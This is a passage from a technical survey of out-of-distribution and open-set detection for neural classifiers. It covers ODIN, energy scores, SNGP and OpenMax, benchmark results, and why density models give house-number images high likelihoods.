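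### Real pictures have a limited range

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images, and ran experiments to find out how much of the problem remains there.

In one experiment, the researchers multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Scaled inputs are no longer valid images, so the researchers also clipped scaled noise to the range from 0 to 1. Confidence still exceeded 95% on at least 98.7% of these images for each of the four networks they tested. When noise is scaled by eight and clipped, nearly nine in ten of its values are at the maximum. Such images are odd, but a camera could in principle record one.

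Ordinary foreign pictures are better evidence about everyday use. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.95 on its own test images.

| Foreign pictures | Mean confidence | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.85 | 78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 72% |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 0.87 | 67% |

Confidence is lower on all three foreign sets than on familiar pictures, so these figures do not show a classifier growing more certain as inputs become stranger. But confidence does not fall far enough, because a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures also accepts at least two thirds of each foreign set. Results varied a lot between networks, with one trained on house numbers accepting only about a third of each foreign set and one trained on CIFAR-100 accepting 83% to 89%.

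The worst results came from noise images that the researchers had adjusted, within a fixed limit per pixel, to maximize the network's confidence. Mean confidence on these images rounded to 1.000 for every network. The AUROC was between 0.00 and 0.04, far below chance, which means the detector scored nearly all of this noise as more familiar than real test images.

Hein and colleagues then trained networks to give every class equal probability when the input was noise, including the most misleading noise a search could find near each sample. The CIFAR-10 network then accepted 12% of house-number images, down from 78%, and lost no accuracy on familiar images. The share of CIFAR-100 images it accepted hardly changed. Scaling an input up far enough still produced 99.9% confidence, as the theorem implies.

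### Reading the same logits differently

Retraining isn't always possible, and several detectors instead compute a different score from the unchanged network's logits. The table compares these scores on two hypothetical pictures. A ten-class network gives a familiar dog photograph a logit of 10 for "dog", 9 for "cat" and 0 for the other eight classes. It gives a foreign picture 6 for one class and 2 for each of the rest. In the last column, the foreign picture is ten times farther out along its ray and there is no fixed term, so its logits become 60 and 20. In every row, a higher score means "more familiar".

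| Score | Familiar dog | Foreign picture | Ten times farther out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.73 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| MSP at temperature 1,000 | 0.1008 | 0.1004 | 0.1037 |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Negative energy | 10.3 | 6.2 | 60.0 |

MSP ranks the foreign picture above the dog because "cat" is a close second for the dog, while the foreign picture has no close second. The other three scores rank this pair correctly, but all four fail in the last column.

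The second row is half of ODIN, a detector that Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. It uses the same temperature scaling as calibration, but Liang and colleagues set the temperature T as high as 1,000. The exponentials are then almost linear, so the score depends on the average gap between the top logit and the others. That average is 9 for the dog and 4 for the foreign picture, and one other logit close to the top hardly affects it. With only two classes there is a single gap, so changing the temperature cannot change how the score ranks inputs.

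ODIN also alters the image before scoring it. It moves each pixel value by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises S, the top softmax probability at temperature T: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)). Confidence tends to respond more steeply to such changes on familiar images, so their scores rise more than those of unfamiliar ones.

On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced FPR@95 for cropped pictures from TinyImageNet (a set of small photographs in 200 classes) from 34.7% to 4.3%. On two other networks, tested with the same two image sets, ODIN reduced it only to 23.4% and 36.7%. In *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) say that many detectors have trouble moving between architectures, though they are arguing for their own method.

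Detection hardly improved when the new inputs resembled the training data. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the remaining 20 as out-of-distribution inputs. FPR@95 fell from 84.1% to 81.1%.

Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's T and ε separately for each foreign dataset, using 1,000 images from that dataset. They report that the choice of tuning images seems unimportant, but a deployed system would have no images from a class nobody anticipated. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) modifies the method so that choosing ε needs no foreign data.

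### Keeping the size of the logits

MSP discards the overall level of the logits, and two simpler scores keep it. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) uses the largest logit directly, with a focus on classifiers that have hundreds of similar classes. Such a network may assign nearly all its probability to dogs but divide it among several breeds, so MSP flags an ordinary photograph of a dog.

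On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit performed almost the same as MSP, with an average AUROC of 90.2% against 90.1%. For a network trained on ImageNet, it reduced FPR@95 from 68% to 56% on pictures of textures and from 64% to 59% on scenes. The average reduction was larger, from 53% to 37%, for a network trained on 365 kinds of scene, but about two thirds of it came from one set of computer-drawn blobs. On 69 other kinds of scene, the test images most similar to the training data, FPR@95 was 88% with MSP and 89% with the maximum logit.

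The energy score takes all the logits into account. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ e^(fᵢ(x)/T),

where fᵢ is the logit of class i. They normally set T to 1 and flag inputs with high energy. At that setting negative energy is never below the maximum logit, and exceeds it by at most log K for K classes, or 2.3 for ten classes. The two scores therefore often agree.

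The log of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the sum of the energy and the largest logit: log MSP = E(x) + max fᵢ(x). Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high maximum logit, so the two terms partly cancel. In one example, a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.2 and 7.1.

The energy score reduced a CIFAR-10 network's average FPR@95 across six out-of-distribution datasets from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC, which measures ranking across all thresholds, rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the datasets, textures and house numbers. The energy score therefore helped mainly at the threshold where FPR@95 is measured.

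"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that energy, unlike softmax confidence, is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. The usual training loss gives only weak support for that, because adding the same number to all of a picture's logits changes the energy but not the loss. Measurements show that familiar pictures do tend to have larger logits, but training does not fix the logits' overall level.

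*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) re-examines the average gap between the top logit and the rest, the quantity that dominates ODIN's score at high temperatures. It reports that out-of-distribution images tend to produce flatter logits, with a lower maximum and higher values for the other classes.

None of these scores removes the linear growth behind Hein and colleagues' theorem. At a temperature of 1,000, an input still reaches a given confidence, but 1,000 times farther along the same ray. The maximum logit and energy sometimes do better. When logits of −1 and −1.5 grow tenfold to −10 and −15, MSP rises from 0.62 to 0.993, but the maximum logit falls, making the input look less familiar. If the top logit is positive, as in the table, both scores also rise without limit.

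### Building distance into the network

The remaining approach changes the network so that its confidence depends on distance from the training data. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises steadily with that distance.

They derive this requirement from a worst-case argument. Training data give no information about the correct labels of foreign inputs, so they assume those labels are as unfavorable to the model as possible. The best prediction is then a mixture of the learned probabilities, weighted by the chance that the input is familiar, and equal probabilities for all classes, weighted by the chance that it is foreign. A model can form this mixture only if it can tell how foreign an input is.

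The SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) method makes two changes to an ordinary network. Spectral normalization limits the weights of the hidden layers so that the features roughly preserve distances between inputs. Without it, the layers can map an unfamiliar input onto the same features as a familiar one, a failure known as feature collapse. A Gaussian process replaces the final layer, and its uncertainty grows as features move away from those of the training examples.

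Liu, Padhy and colleagues show why SNGP needs both spectral normalization and a Gaussian process, using a small problem with two classes shaped like interlocking crescents. With spectral normalization alone, the ordinary final layer stayed confident far from the data. When they used only the Gaussian process, collapsed features made some out-of-distribution points resemble training data. Combining the two gave low confidence away from the crescents. On larger image and text tasks, they report that SNGP consistently beat other methods that use a single network.

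The new final layer removes the linear growth that the theorem relies on, much as an RBF network does. But the developer has to retrain the network and needs a distance measure that reflects meaning, since two sentences can share most of their words and mean opposite things. The worst-case argument can also be too cautious for inputs that differ only slightly from the training data. If a network trained to recognize trucks is shown a pickup truck, "truck" is a better guess than equal probabilities, as the paper acknowledges. Scores based on distance in an existing network's features avoid the retraining but remain vulnerable to feature collapse.

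### Models without a fixed list of classes

Most of these experiments used small image classifiers. Current vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images, mostly use transformers. The ReLU proof does not cover transformers because their attention and normalization steps are not piecewise affine, so researchers have to test whether these models are overconfident on strange inputs.

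Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested ten such models in *OODBench*. They argue that nobody can construct a novel class for these models, because the models have no closed list of classes and most developers do not publish the training data. The benchmark instead contains objects from common categories that have little to do with the main scene or appear in an unusual form. Most of these cases are closer to covariate shift than to semantic shift.

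Lin and colleagues' dataset contains about 40,000 yes-or-no items. To select them, they used several models that score how well an image matches a caption, picked out objects with anomalous scores, and had people check the result. Performance dropped notably on these items even though the categories were ordinary. Some of that drop is expected because the selection favored objects that related models already handled badly.

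The benchmark's questions progress from recognizing objects to counting and logical reasoning, and Lin and colleagues present the results as a measure of performance, not confidence. A confidence threshold can catch wrong answers only if the model is less sure of them, and lower accuracy does not show whether it was.

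## Adding a "none of these" answer to an image classifier

A detector that thresholds confidence or a logit leaves the classifier's list of classes unchanged. Another option is to add "unknown" to the list, with its own probability. A developer could train that entry on sample outliers, but no sample covers the classes nobody anticipated. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, instead computed the probability of "unknown" from the scores of an ordinary trained network. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, credit the resulting method, OpenMax, as the first deep-learning approach to the problem.

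### Open-space risk

OpenMax relies on a definition from *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013). The paper considers a classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs with a flat boundary. The classifier labels everything on one side "dog", although the training dogs occupy only a small part of that side. A raccoon that falls there is also labeled "dog", however far it is from any training example.

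Scheirer and colleagues call the space far from known data open space. Open-space risk is the share of the region labeled "dog" that consists of open space:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier answers "dog" and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space labeled "dog", and S is a large ball containing O and all the training images of dogs.

Suppose the classifier uses a single measurement, the training dogs lie between 2 and 4, anything from 1 to 5 counts as near them, and S runs from −20 to 20. A classifier that answers "dog" for every value above 1 covers 19 units, 15 of them open space, so its risk is 15/19, or 0.79. Adding a second boundary at 6 reduces the range to 5 units, 1 of them open space, and lowers the risk to 0.20. Scheirer and colleagues built a classifier that adds such a boundary. It minimizes R_O(f) + λ·R_E(f), where R_E is the error on the training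 data and λ determines how much that error counts.

The formula gives every part of open space the same weight, whether or not real inputs fall there. Scheirer and colleagues present it as one possible definition and note that a more precise one would need assumptions about how common the unknown classes are. The formula also doesn't specify how to measure distance. Bendale and Boult measured distance between sets of logits, because pixel distances are a poor guide to what a picture shows.

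### How OpenMax computes the extra probability

OpenMax starts from a network that has finished training and adds two steps for each class.

1. Run the class's training images through the network, keep those it classifies correctly, and average their logits. The result is the class's mean activation vector. For hammerhead sharks, it has high values for other sharks and large fish as well, and low values for birds and baseballs.
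2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the mean, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (the 20 largest in the main experiment). Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, motivates this choice. The fitted curve gives F(d), the estimated probability that an image at distance d is an outlier for the class. F is near 0 at ordinary distances and approaches 1 beyond the most unusual training images.

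For a new image, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and revises the top α logits. It multiplies the logit of the class at rank i by ω = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · F(d), so it can reduce the highest-ranked logits the most. It adds up the amounts removed to get a logit for the "unknown" class, then applies softmax to all the logits to get probabilities. The system rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a set minimum.

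The paper's pseudocode has 1 − F where this formula has F. Using 1 − F would penalize the most typical images. The paper's text describes the version given here.

As an example, take a donkey shown to the classifier of cats, dogs and horses, with invented numbers and α = 3.

| Class | Logit | Softmax | F(d) | Fraction kept | Revised logit | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 6 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.24 |
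| Dog | 3 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Unknown | – | – | – | – | 4 | 0.64 |

The score for "horse" drops by 3 and the score for "dog" by 1, so "unknown" gets 4, which is the highest score. This result depends on F for "horse" being 0.75. If real horses often produced logits close to 6, 3 and 1, F for "horse" might be 0.05. The score for "horse" would then drop only from 6 to 5.8, and OpenMax would classify the donkey as a horse with a probability of 0.96.

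Bendale and Boult prove that a threshold on the unknown probability limits open-space risk, because F rises steadily with distance. This deals with the ever-growing logits in Hein and colleagues' theorem, which end up far from every class mean. But the proof covers only distances between logits, so it doesn't guarantee that an image of a new class will produce unusual logits.

### The ImageNet test

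Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, which classified about 57% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly. They combined the 50,000 validation pictures with 15,000 from 360 categories that ImageNet had dropped after 2010, and 15,000 of the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had generated. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold (a gain of 4.3%), and 9,847 more than the same network without any threshold (12.3%).

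Fooling images made up nearly a fifth of the test, and OpenMax was particularly good at rejecting them. The search that produced them had raised one class's score without adjusting those of related classes, which left an unusual pattern of logits. Ordinary pictures of a new class don't have this pattern. OpenMax failed to reject some images from dropped categories close to current ones, and some of objects that merely looked like a known class. Bendale and Boult expected this for finely divided categories such as species of shark, and partly for that reason they still required the top probability to reach a minimum.

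### A better classifier does as well

Many specialized methods followed OpenMax, and most reported large gains over softmax confidence. Vaze and colleagues suspected that part of the gain came from better training. They trained a small network on the field's standard benchmarks using three methods, including ordinary training, and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones.

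They then retrained the plain classifier for longer, with label smoothing and more varied alterations of the training pictures, and made the same changes to the training of ARPL + CS, one of the best specialized methods. For each class, ARPL + CS learns a point in feature space that represents everything outside that class. It also trains on generated samples that stand in for unknown classes. The table gives AUROC in percent.

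| Benchmark (known / unknown classes) | Plain softmax, as first reported | ARPL + CS, as first reported | ARPL + CS, retrained | Plain softmax, retrained | Maximum logit, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (6 / 4) | 97.8 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| House numbers (6 / 4) | 88.6 | 96.7 | 96.8 | 96.0 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (6 / 4) | 67.7 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 90.1 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 (4 / 10) | 81.6 | 97.1 | 98.1 | 95.6 | 97.9 |
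| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 (4 / 50) | 80.5 | 95.1 | 96.7 | 94.0 | 96.5 |
| TinyImageNet (20 / 180) | 57.7 | 78.2 | 82.5 | 82.7 | 83.0 |

On average, retraining raised the plain classifier's score by about 14 points, and switching from softmax confidence to the maximum logit added less than 2 more. The retrained specialized method and the maximum logit scored within a tenth of a point of each other. The training recipe that made unknown classes easier to detect included label smoothing, which makes confidence a worse guide to errors on familiar images.

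On ImageNet, accuracy was less closely correlated with detection of unknown classes across different kinds of network. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family, both correlations were at least 0.99. A vision transformer did better than expected from its accuracy, but its earlier training had included some of the supposedly unknown classes.

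Vaze and colleagues suggest calibration as the explanation, reasoning that a more accurate network should be better calibrated and therefore less confident about new classes. But calibration only constrains confidence on familiar inputs, so it doesn't explain why the benefit carries over to novel ones.

### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Standard benchmarks don't make clear what a detector has learned. A network trained on airplanes, cars, ships and trucks may reject bees and porcupines because of colors and backgrounds, without recognizing anything about the objects. Vaze and colleagues therefore built the Semantic Shift Benchmark, in which unknown classes differ from known ones in documented ways.

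One of its parts contains only birds, another only cars and a third only aircraft. Each bird picture is labeled for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and an unknown species counts as hard if it shares many of them with a known species. The fourth part uses ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known set. Its unknown classes are two further sets of 1,000 from the larger ImageNet database, one close to the known classes in the database's tree of categories and one far from them.

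The maximum logit had an AUROC of 88.3% on the easy bird set and 79.3% on the hard one, and 78.7% and 72.8% on the corresponding ImageNet sets. An improved version of ARPL was 4 to 5 points worse on birds and about 1 point better on ImageNet. Raising the number of unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 reduced AUROC by only about 0.6 points. The unknown classes' similarity to the known ones thus mattered far more than how many unknown classes there were. Yet the field's usual measure of difficulty, the "openness" that Scheirer and colleagues introduced, depends only on the number of classes.

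### The familiarity hypothesis

To explain why such a simple score works, *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that the maximum logit works mainly by detecting that familiar features are missing, and hardly at all by detecting new ones.

A network computes the logit for class k as the weighted sum Σ w_kj · z_j, where z_j is the activation of feature j. This activation is typically positive when a certain pattern appears in the picture and zero otherwise. A donkey has fewer of the patterns that count toward "dog", "cat" or "horse", so all three logits tend to be lower. The network has no feature for whatever is distinctive about a donkey, because learning one would not have helped it classify the training images.

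Counts of active features fit this account. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, about 10 features exceeded an activation of 1 for a picture of a known class, compared with 6 for a new class. Dietterich and Guyer also blurred the main object in a set of photographs to find which features depended on it. They then compared the logits of 857 pictures of new classes with the average for known ones. In the picture that the detector scored as most novel, weaker activation of features that normally signal the object's presence accounted for 6.2 of the 7.5 drop in the logit. Across all 857 pictures, such features explained nearly all the variation in the score.

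They also tested three predictions:

- The maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance, which gives weight to features irrelevant to the class in question. On CIFAR-10 the AUROC was 0.88 for the logit and 0.60 for the distance.
- Hiding a known object should make it look novel. When the researchers blurred the known objects, AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance.
- Training on additional classes should improve detection by creating more informative features. Adding 80 CIFAR-100 classes to a network with ten known ones raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89.

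The first result doesn't hold everywhere, since the distance beat softmax confidence on some new classes in Jaeger and colleagues' tests. The third result fits many explanations, because broader training improves most detectors. The second fits fewer, but blurring only imitates real concealment, and the detector was already weak.

Later experiments are mostly consistent with the hypothesis. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports that a digit classifier detects noise more easily than characters from other alphabets, which share strokes with digits. We would also expect this result if stranger inputs were easier to detect for some other reason. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that detectors limited to familiar features consistently miss anomalies made up of new features that the network represents poorly, which is harder to explain without the hypothesis. The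 paper proposes adding new features to the model.

### A new object beside a familiar one

Suppose a dog has four visible parts, each adding 2.5 to the logit for "dog", and the detector flags pictures whose highest logit is below 6. A picture of a dog alone gets 10. A picture of a donkey alone, with one dog-like part, gets 2.5, and the detector flags it. If the dog stands beside the donkey or in front of it, the dog's four parts are still visible, so the logit stays at 10 or above and the detector misses the donkey. If the donkey stands in front and hides two of the dog's parts, the dog contributes only 5, and the detector may flag the picture, as it would for a dog half hidden by a sofa.

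This calculation assumes that the donkey does not lower the dog's score. In a real network, the donkey can activate features with negative weights for "dog", or take up so much of the picture that the dog's features weaken. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that a familiar object would mask a new one, but didn't test this.

An example from Bendale and Boult shows that a second object can disturb the scores. In an ImageNet picture containing a jeep and an agama, a kind of lizard, OpenMax rejected the match with the labeled class, "agama", and the highest probability was only 0.26, for "jeep". It accepted both objects when they were cropped separately. Both classes were known, so both added to the logits, but an object from an unknown class may add almost nothing.

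As a remedy, Dietterich and Guyer recommend locating the objects first and scoring each one separately, which the crops also illustrate. This works only if the locating step finds objects of unknown classes. They suggest training a general detector of "interesting image content" and treating a region as possibly novel if it looks interesting but activates few known features.

False alarms caused by hidden objects need a different response from real discoveries. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024), a dissertation supervised by Dietterich, argues that a system built to spot unusual objects may perform poorly when lighting, viewing angle or occlusion changes. The dissertation introduces a test set of wildlife-camera pictures with several kinds of novelty and a baseline system that tries to identify the kind of novelty before choosing a response.

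### Recent work on similar classes

New classes that share many features with known ones remain the main difficulty. A classifier can confidently mistake such a class for a known one, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) return to Scheirer and colleagues' aim of leaving as much space as possible unclaimed. They train networks to place each class in a compact cluster, well apart from the others, and adjust the amount of label smoothing for each training picture. Pictures already well separated from competing classes get more smoothing, which weakens the pull toward their own cluster, while pictures close to a competing class get less, which strengthens it. This generally improved four existing training methods on the Semantic Shift Benchmark, by up to 4.7%. Accuracy on known classes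 also rose, so some of the improvement in detection may come from the link Vaze and colleagues found between the two.

Other researchers keep the network and change only the score. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* applies its score, the gap between the top logit and the rest, to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and can therefore take its known classes from a list of names. When the list was ImageNet's classes and the novel inputs were semantically different pictures, the score's FPR@95 on a large version of CLIP was about 6 points lower than that of an earlier score called MCM.

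Training on very large collections of pictures and text exposes models to far more classes, which may leave fewer classes unknown to them. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 vision-language models on 30,752 pictures covering 560 concepts. Later models did not always recognize more of the concepts, and a model with a better overall result could still be worse in some categories. The benchmark measures whether models recognize a concept, not whether they decline to answer when they don't.

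## Image models that find house numbers likelier than their own training pictures

The detectors described so far depend on a classifier, which learns little beyond what separates its classes. Another approach is to model the pictures themselves, without labels. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a probability density to the training inputs and making no prediction where that density is low, because the classifier has probably had few examples to learn from there and its answer deserves little trust.

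Researchers long thought it impractical to detect unfamiliar photographs by their low likelihood under a density model, because they could not learn a good enough density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on newer models in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained three kinds of density model on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, and computed likelihoods for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. All three gave the house numbers higher likelihoods than their own training pictures.

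### How a normalizing flow computes a likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues focused on normalizing flows, which compute an exact density. A flow is an invertible function f that turns a picture x into a list z of the same length. Training adjusts f so that the lists for the training pictures resemble draws from a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. Running f backward on a random draw from that distribution produces a new picture.

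The density of a picture follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log density of z under the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. Suppose x is a single number and f(x) = 2x. Each interval of x maps to an interval of z that is twice as long but holds the same probability, so the density at x is twice the density at z. At x = 0, z is also 0, where the Gaussian density is 0.40, so the density at x is 0.80.

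Computing the determinant for an arbitrary function of thousands of numbers would take a great deal of computation. Flows avoid this with coupling layers. Each layer splits the numbers into two halves and copies one half unchanged. Neural networks then use the copied half to compute how to scale and shift the other half. The layer is easy to undo because the copied half remains available, and its log determinant is the sum of the logs of the scale factors. A flow stacks many such layers and mixes the numbers between them.

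A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually report likelihood in bits per dimension, which they get by dividing the negative base-2 log of the likelihood by that count. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

### The experiment with house numbers

The main tests used a small version of a flow called Glow. The table gives average bits per dimension for two training sets, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (grayscale pictures of clothing).

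| Glow trained on | Familiar test pictures | Novel pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

A difference of 1.075 bits in each of 3,072 dimensions adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the model gives a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test picture. The whole distribution of likelihoods is higher for house numbers, so a few outliers don't explain the gap.

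A flow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than its own training pictures. One trained on ImageNet did the same for house numbers and, by a modest margin, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST results recurred with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the preceding ones, and with a variational autoencoder, which represents pictures as short codes. Averaging five separately trained flows changed almost nothing. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout.

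The effect disappears when the training and test sets are swapped. A flow trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 pictures a lower likelihood than house numbers, and a flow trained on digits gives pictures of clothing a lower likelihood than digits.

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) tested a detector that flags images with low likelihood. Using Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUROC of 0.083 on house numbers, far worse than guessing. Flagging high likelihoods instead would raise that to 0.917, but it would make the detector fail on random noise, where the low-likelihood rule scored 1.000.

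### Same center, less spread

The volume term in the likelihood does not alone explain why house numbers score higher than the training pictures. The other term, the Gaussian term, was slightly lower for house numbers, as a detector needs, and the volume term raised the total. But when Nalisnick and colleagues built a version of Glow in which the volume term is the same for every input, the model still assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers.

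This simpler flow allows an approximate calculation. The average pixel values of the two collections are similar, so one can expand the log density to second order around a shared mean x₀:

E_SVHN[log p(x)] − E_CIFAR[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)}

Here E is an average over a collection, Σ is the covariance of its pixels, and ∇² log p is the curvature of the log density. This flow's log density curves downward, as a Gaussian's does, so a collection that varies less around the same center has a higher average log density. The variances in the three color channels, summed over the picture, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The flow's weights affect the predicted size of the gap in average log density but can't reverse its sign.

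The explanation also fits the other pairs. ImageNet has the largest variance of the color collections, and swapping the training and test collections reverses the sign of the formula. If the explanation is right, moving every pixel value toward middle gray should raise the likelihood, and it did for both CIFAR-10 and house numbers. But the expansion is accurate only near the mean, and the calculation covers only flows with a constant volume term.

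Serrà and colleagues attribute the effect to complexity. Across their datasets, a picture's log-likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation below −0.9 with its size after lossless compression. They also averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, and its likelihood rose at each step. Averaging reduces the variance of noise as well as its complexity, so this experiment doesn't show which of the two raised the likelihood.

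In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that a flow's coupling layers mostly learn local correlations between pixels, which are much the same in all photographs, instead of what the pictures show. The likelihoods from Nalisnick and colleagues are consistent with this. Glow needs 2.057 bits per dimension for house numbers after training on house numbers, only 0.33 fewer than after training on animals and vehicles. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that flows detect novelty better when they model the features of a pretrained image network instead of pixels.

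### High density without samples

Samples from a distribution fall in a region called its typical set, which need not be where the density is highest. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that this explains the house-number result.

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in a CIFAR-10 picture, has its highest density at the origin, but its samples practically never land near there. The log density at distance r from the origin is a constant minus r²/2. For a sample, r² is the sum of 3,072 squared draws that average 1 each, so it is close to 3,072 and r is close to 55.4. Nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58. The density at the origin is e¹⁵³⁶ times the density at radius 55.4, but there is almost no space near the origin, because the space available at distance r grows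 in proportion to r³⁰⁷¹.

When trained on CIFAR-10, the flow model Glow also assigns a far higher likelihood to a plain gray image than to any photograph in its training set. It needs only 0.589 bits per dimension for the gray image, although the training set contains nothing so featureless.

This suggests flagging likelihoods that are unusually high or low. A typicality test compares the average log-likelihood of a batch of inputs with the average for familiar data, and flags the batch if the two differ by more than a threshold. The average log-likelihood of house numbers is more than one bit per dimension higher than that of CIFAR-10, so even a moderately sized batch stands out. Nalisnick and colleagues report that the test worked on several of the dataset pairs where likelihood alone had failed.

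Serrà and colleagues object that the test needs a batch of inputs of the same type. A system that receives one strange picture among thousands of ordinary ones has no such batch, and the likelihoods of single pictures vary much more than batch averages do. Larger batches don't help if a novel collection has the same average likelihood as the familiar one.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, dispute this explanation. It assumes that house numbers lie where the true distribution of the training pictures has high density. If that distribution contains no house numbers, a perfect model would give them a density of zero, and their high likelihood must come from errors in the model. Zhang and colleagues consider model error the more plausible cause and show that very small errors are enough to produce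 the effect.

The published likelihoods show how small this mistake can be. Suppose a model matches Glow trained on CIFAR-10, except that it reserves one billionth of its probability for house numbers and distributes that share as Glow trained on SVHN would. The factor of a billion adds 30 bits per picture, or 0.01 per dimension, so house numbers take at most 2.07 bits per dimension, still far below the 3.46 for CIFAR-10 test pictures. The mistake adds only about a billionth of a bit per picture to the training loss, so training has almost no effect on it.

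In this example too, house numbers have a high density but a tiny total probability, as in the typical-set account. The disagreement is over whether this would also be true of a perfect model. If it would, better training cannot help and the detection rule has to change.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* separately objects that what counts as typical depends on the quantity a test measures. In the Gaussian example, the origin's distance of zero is highly unusual, but the average of its coordinates looks normal because that average is close to zero for every sample. A point whose coordinates all equal 1 is at exactly the typical distance of 55.4, but its average is about 55 standard deviations from the usual value.

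### Comparing the likelihood with a second score

Most other repairs subtract the part of the likelihood that comes from irrelevant features. Ren, Liu and colleagues developed one in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) for identifying bacteria from DNA, where an estimated 60% to 80% of sequences belong to bacteria not yet known. A density model trained on known bacteria separated them from new ones with an AUROC of only 0.626. Its likelihood depended heavily on the share of a sequence's letters that were G or C, which can be similar in unrelated bacteria.

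Ren and colleagues treat an input as a background part and a meaningful part, generated independently, so that p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S). They train a second model of the same design on copies of the training data with letters replaced at random, usually 10% to 20% of them. The replacements damage the patterns specific to known bacteria but leave much of the general composition. The score is the log-likelihood ratio, log p(x) − log p₀(x), where p₀ is the second model. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels. The ratio raised the AUROC on bacteria to 0.755 and also clearly improved on plain likelihood for images.

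The two models may not describe the background equally well, and the developer has to choose the replacement rate. Ren and colleagues chose it using novel inputs from a different source than the test data, but they also showed that simulated novel inputs can be used instead.

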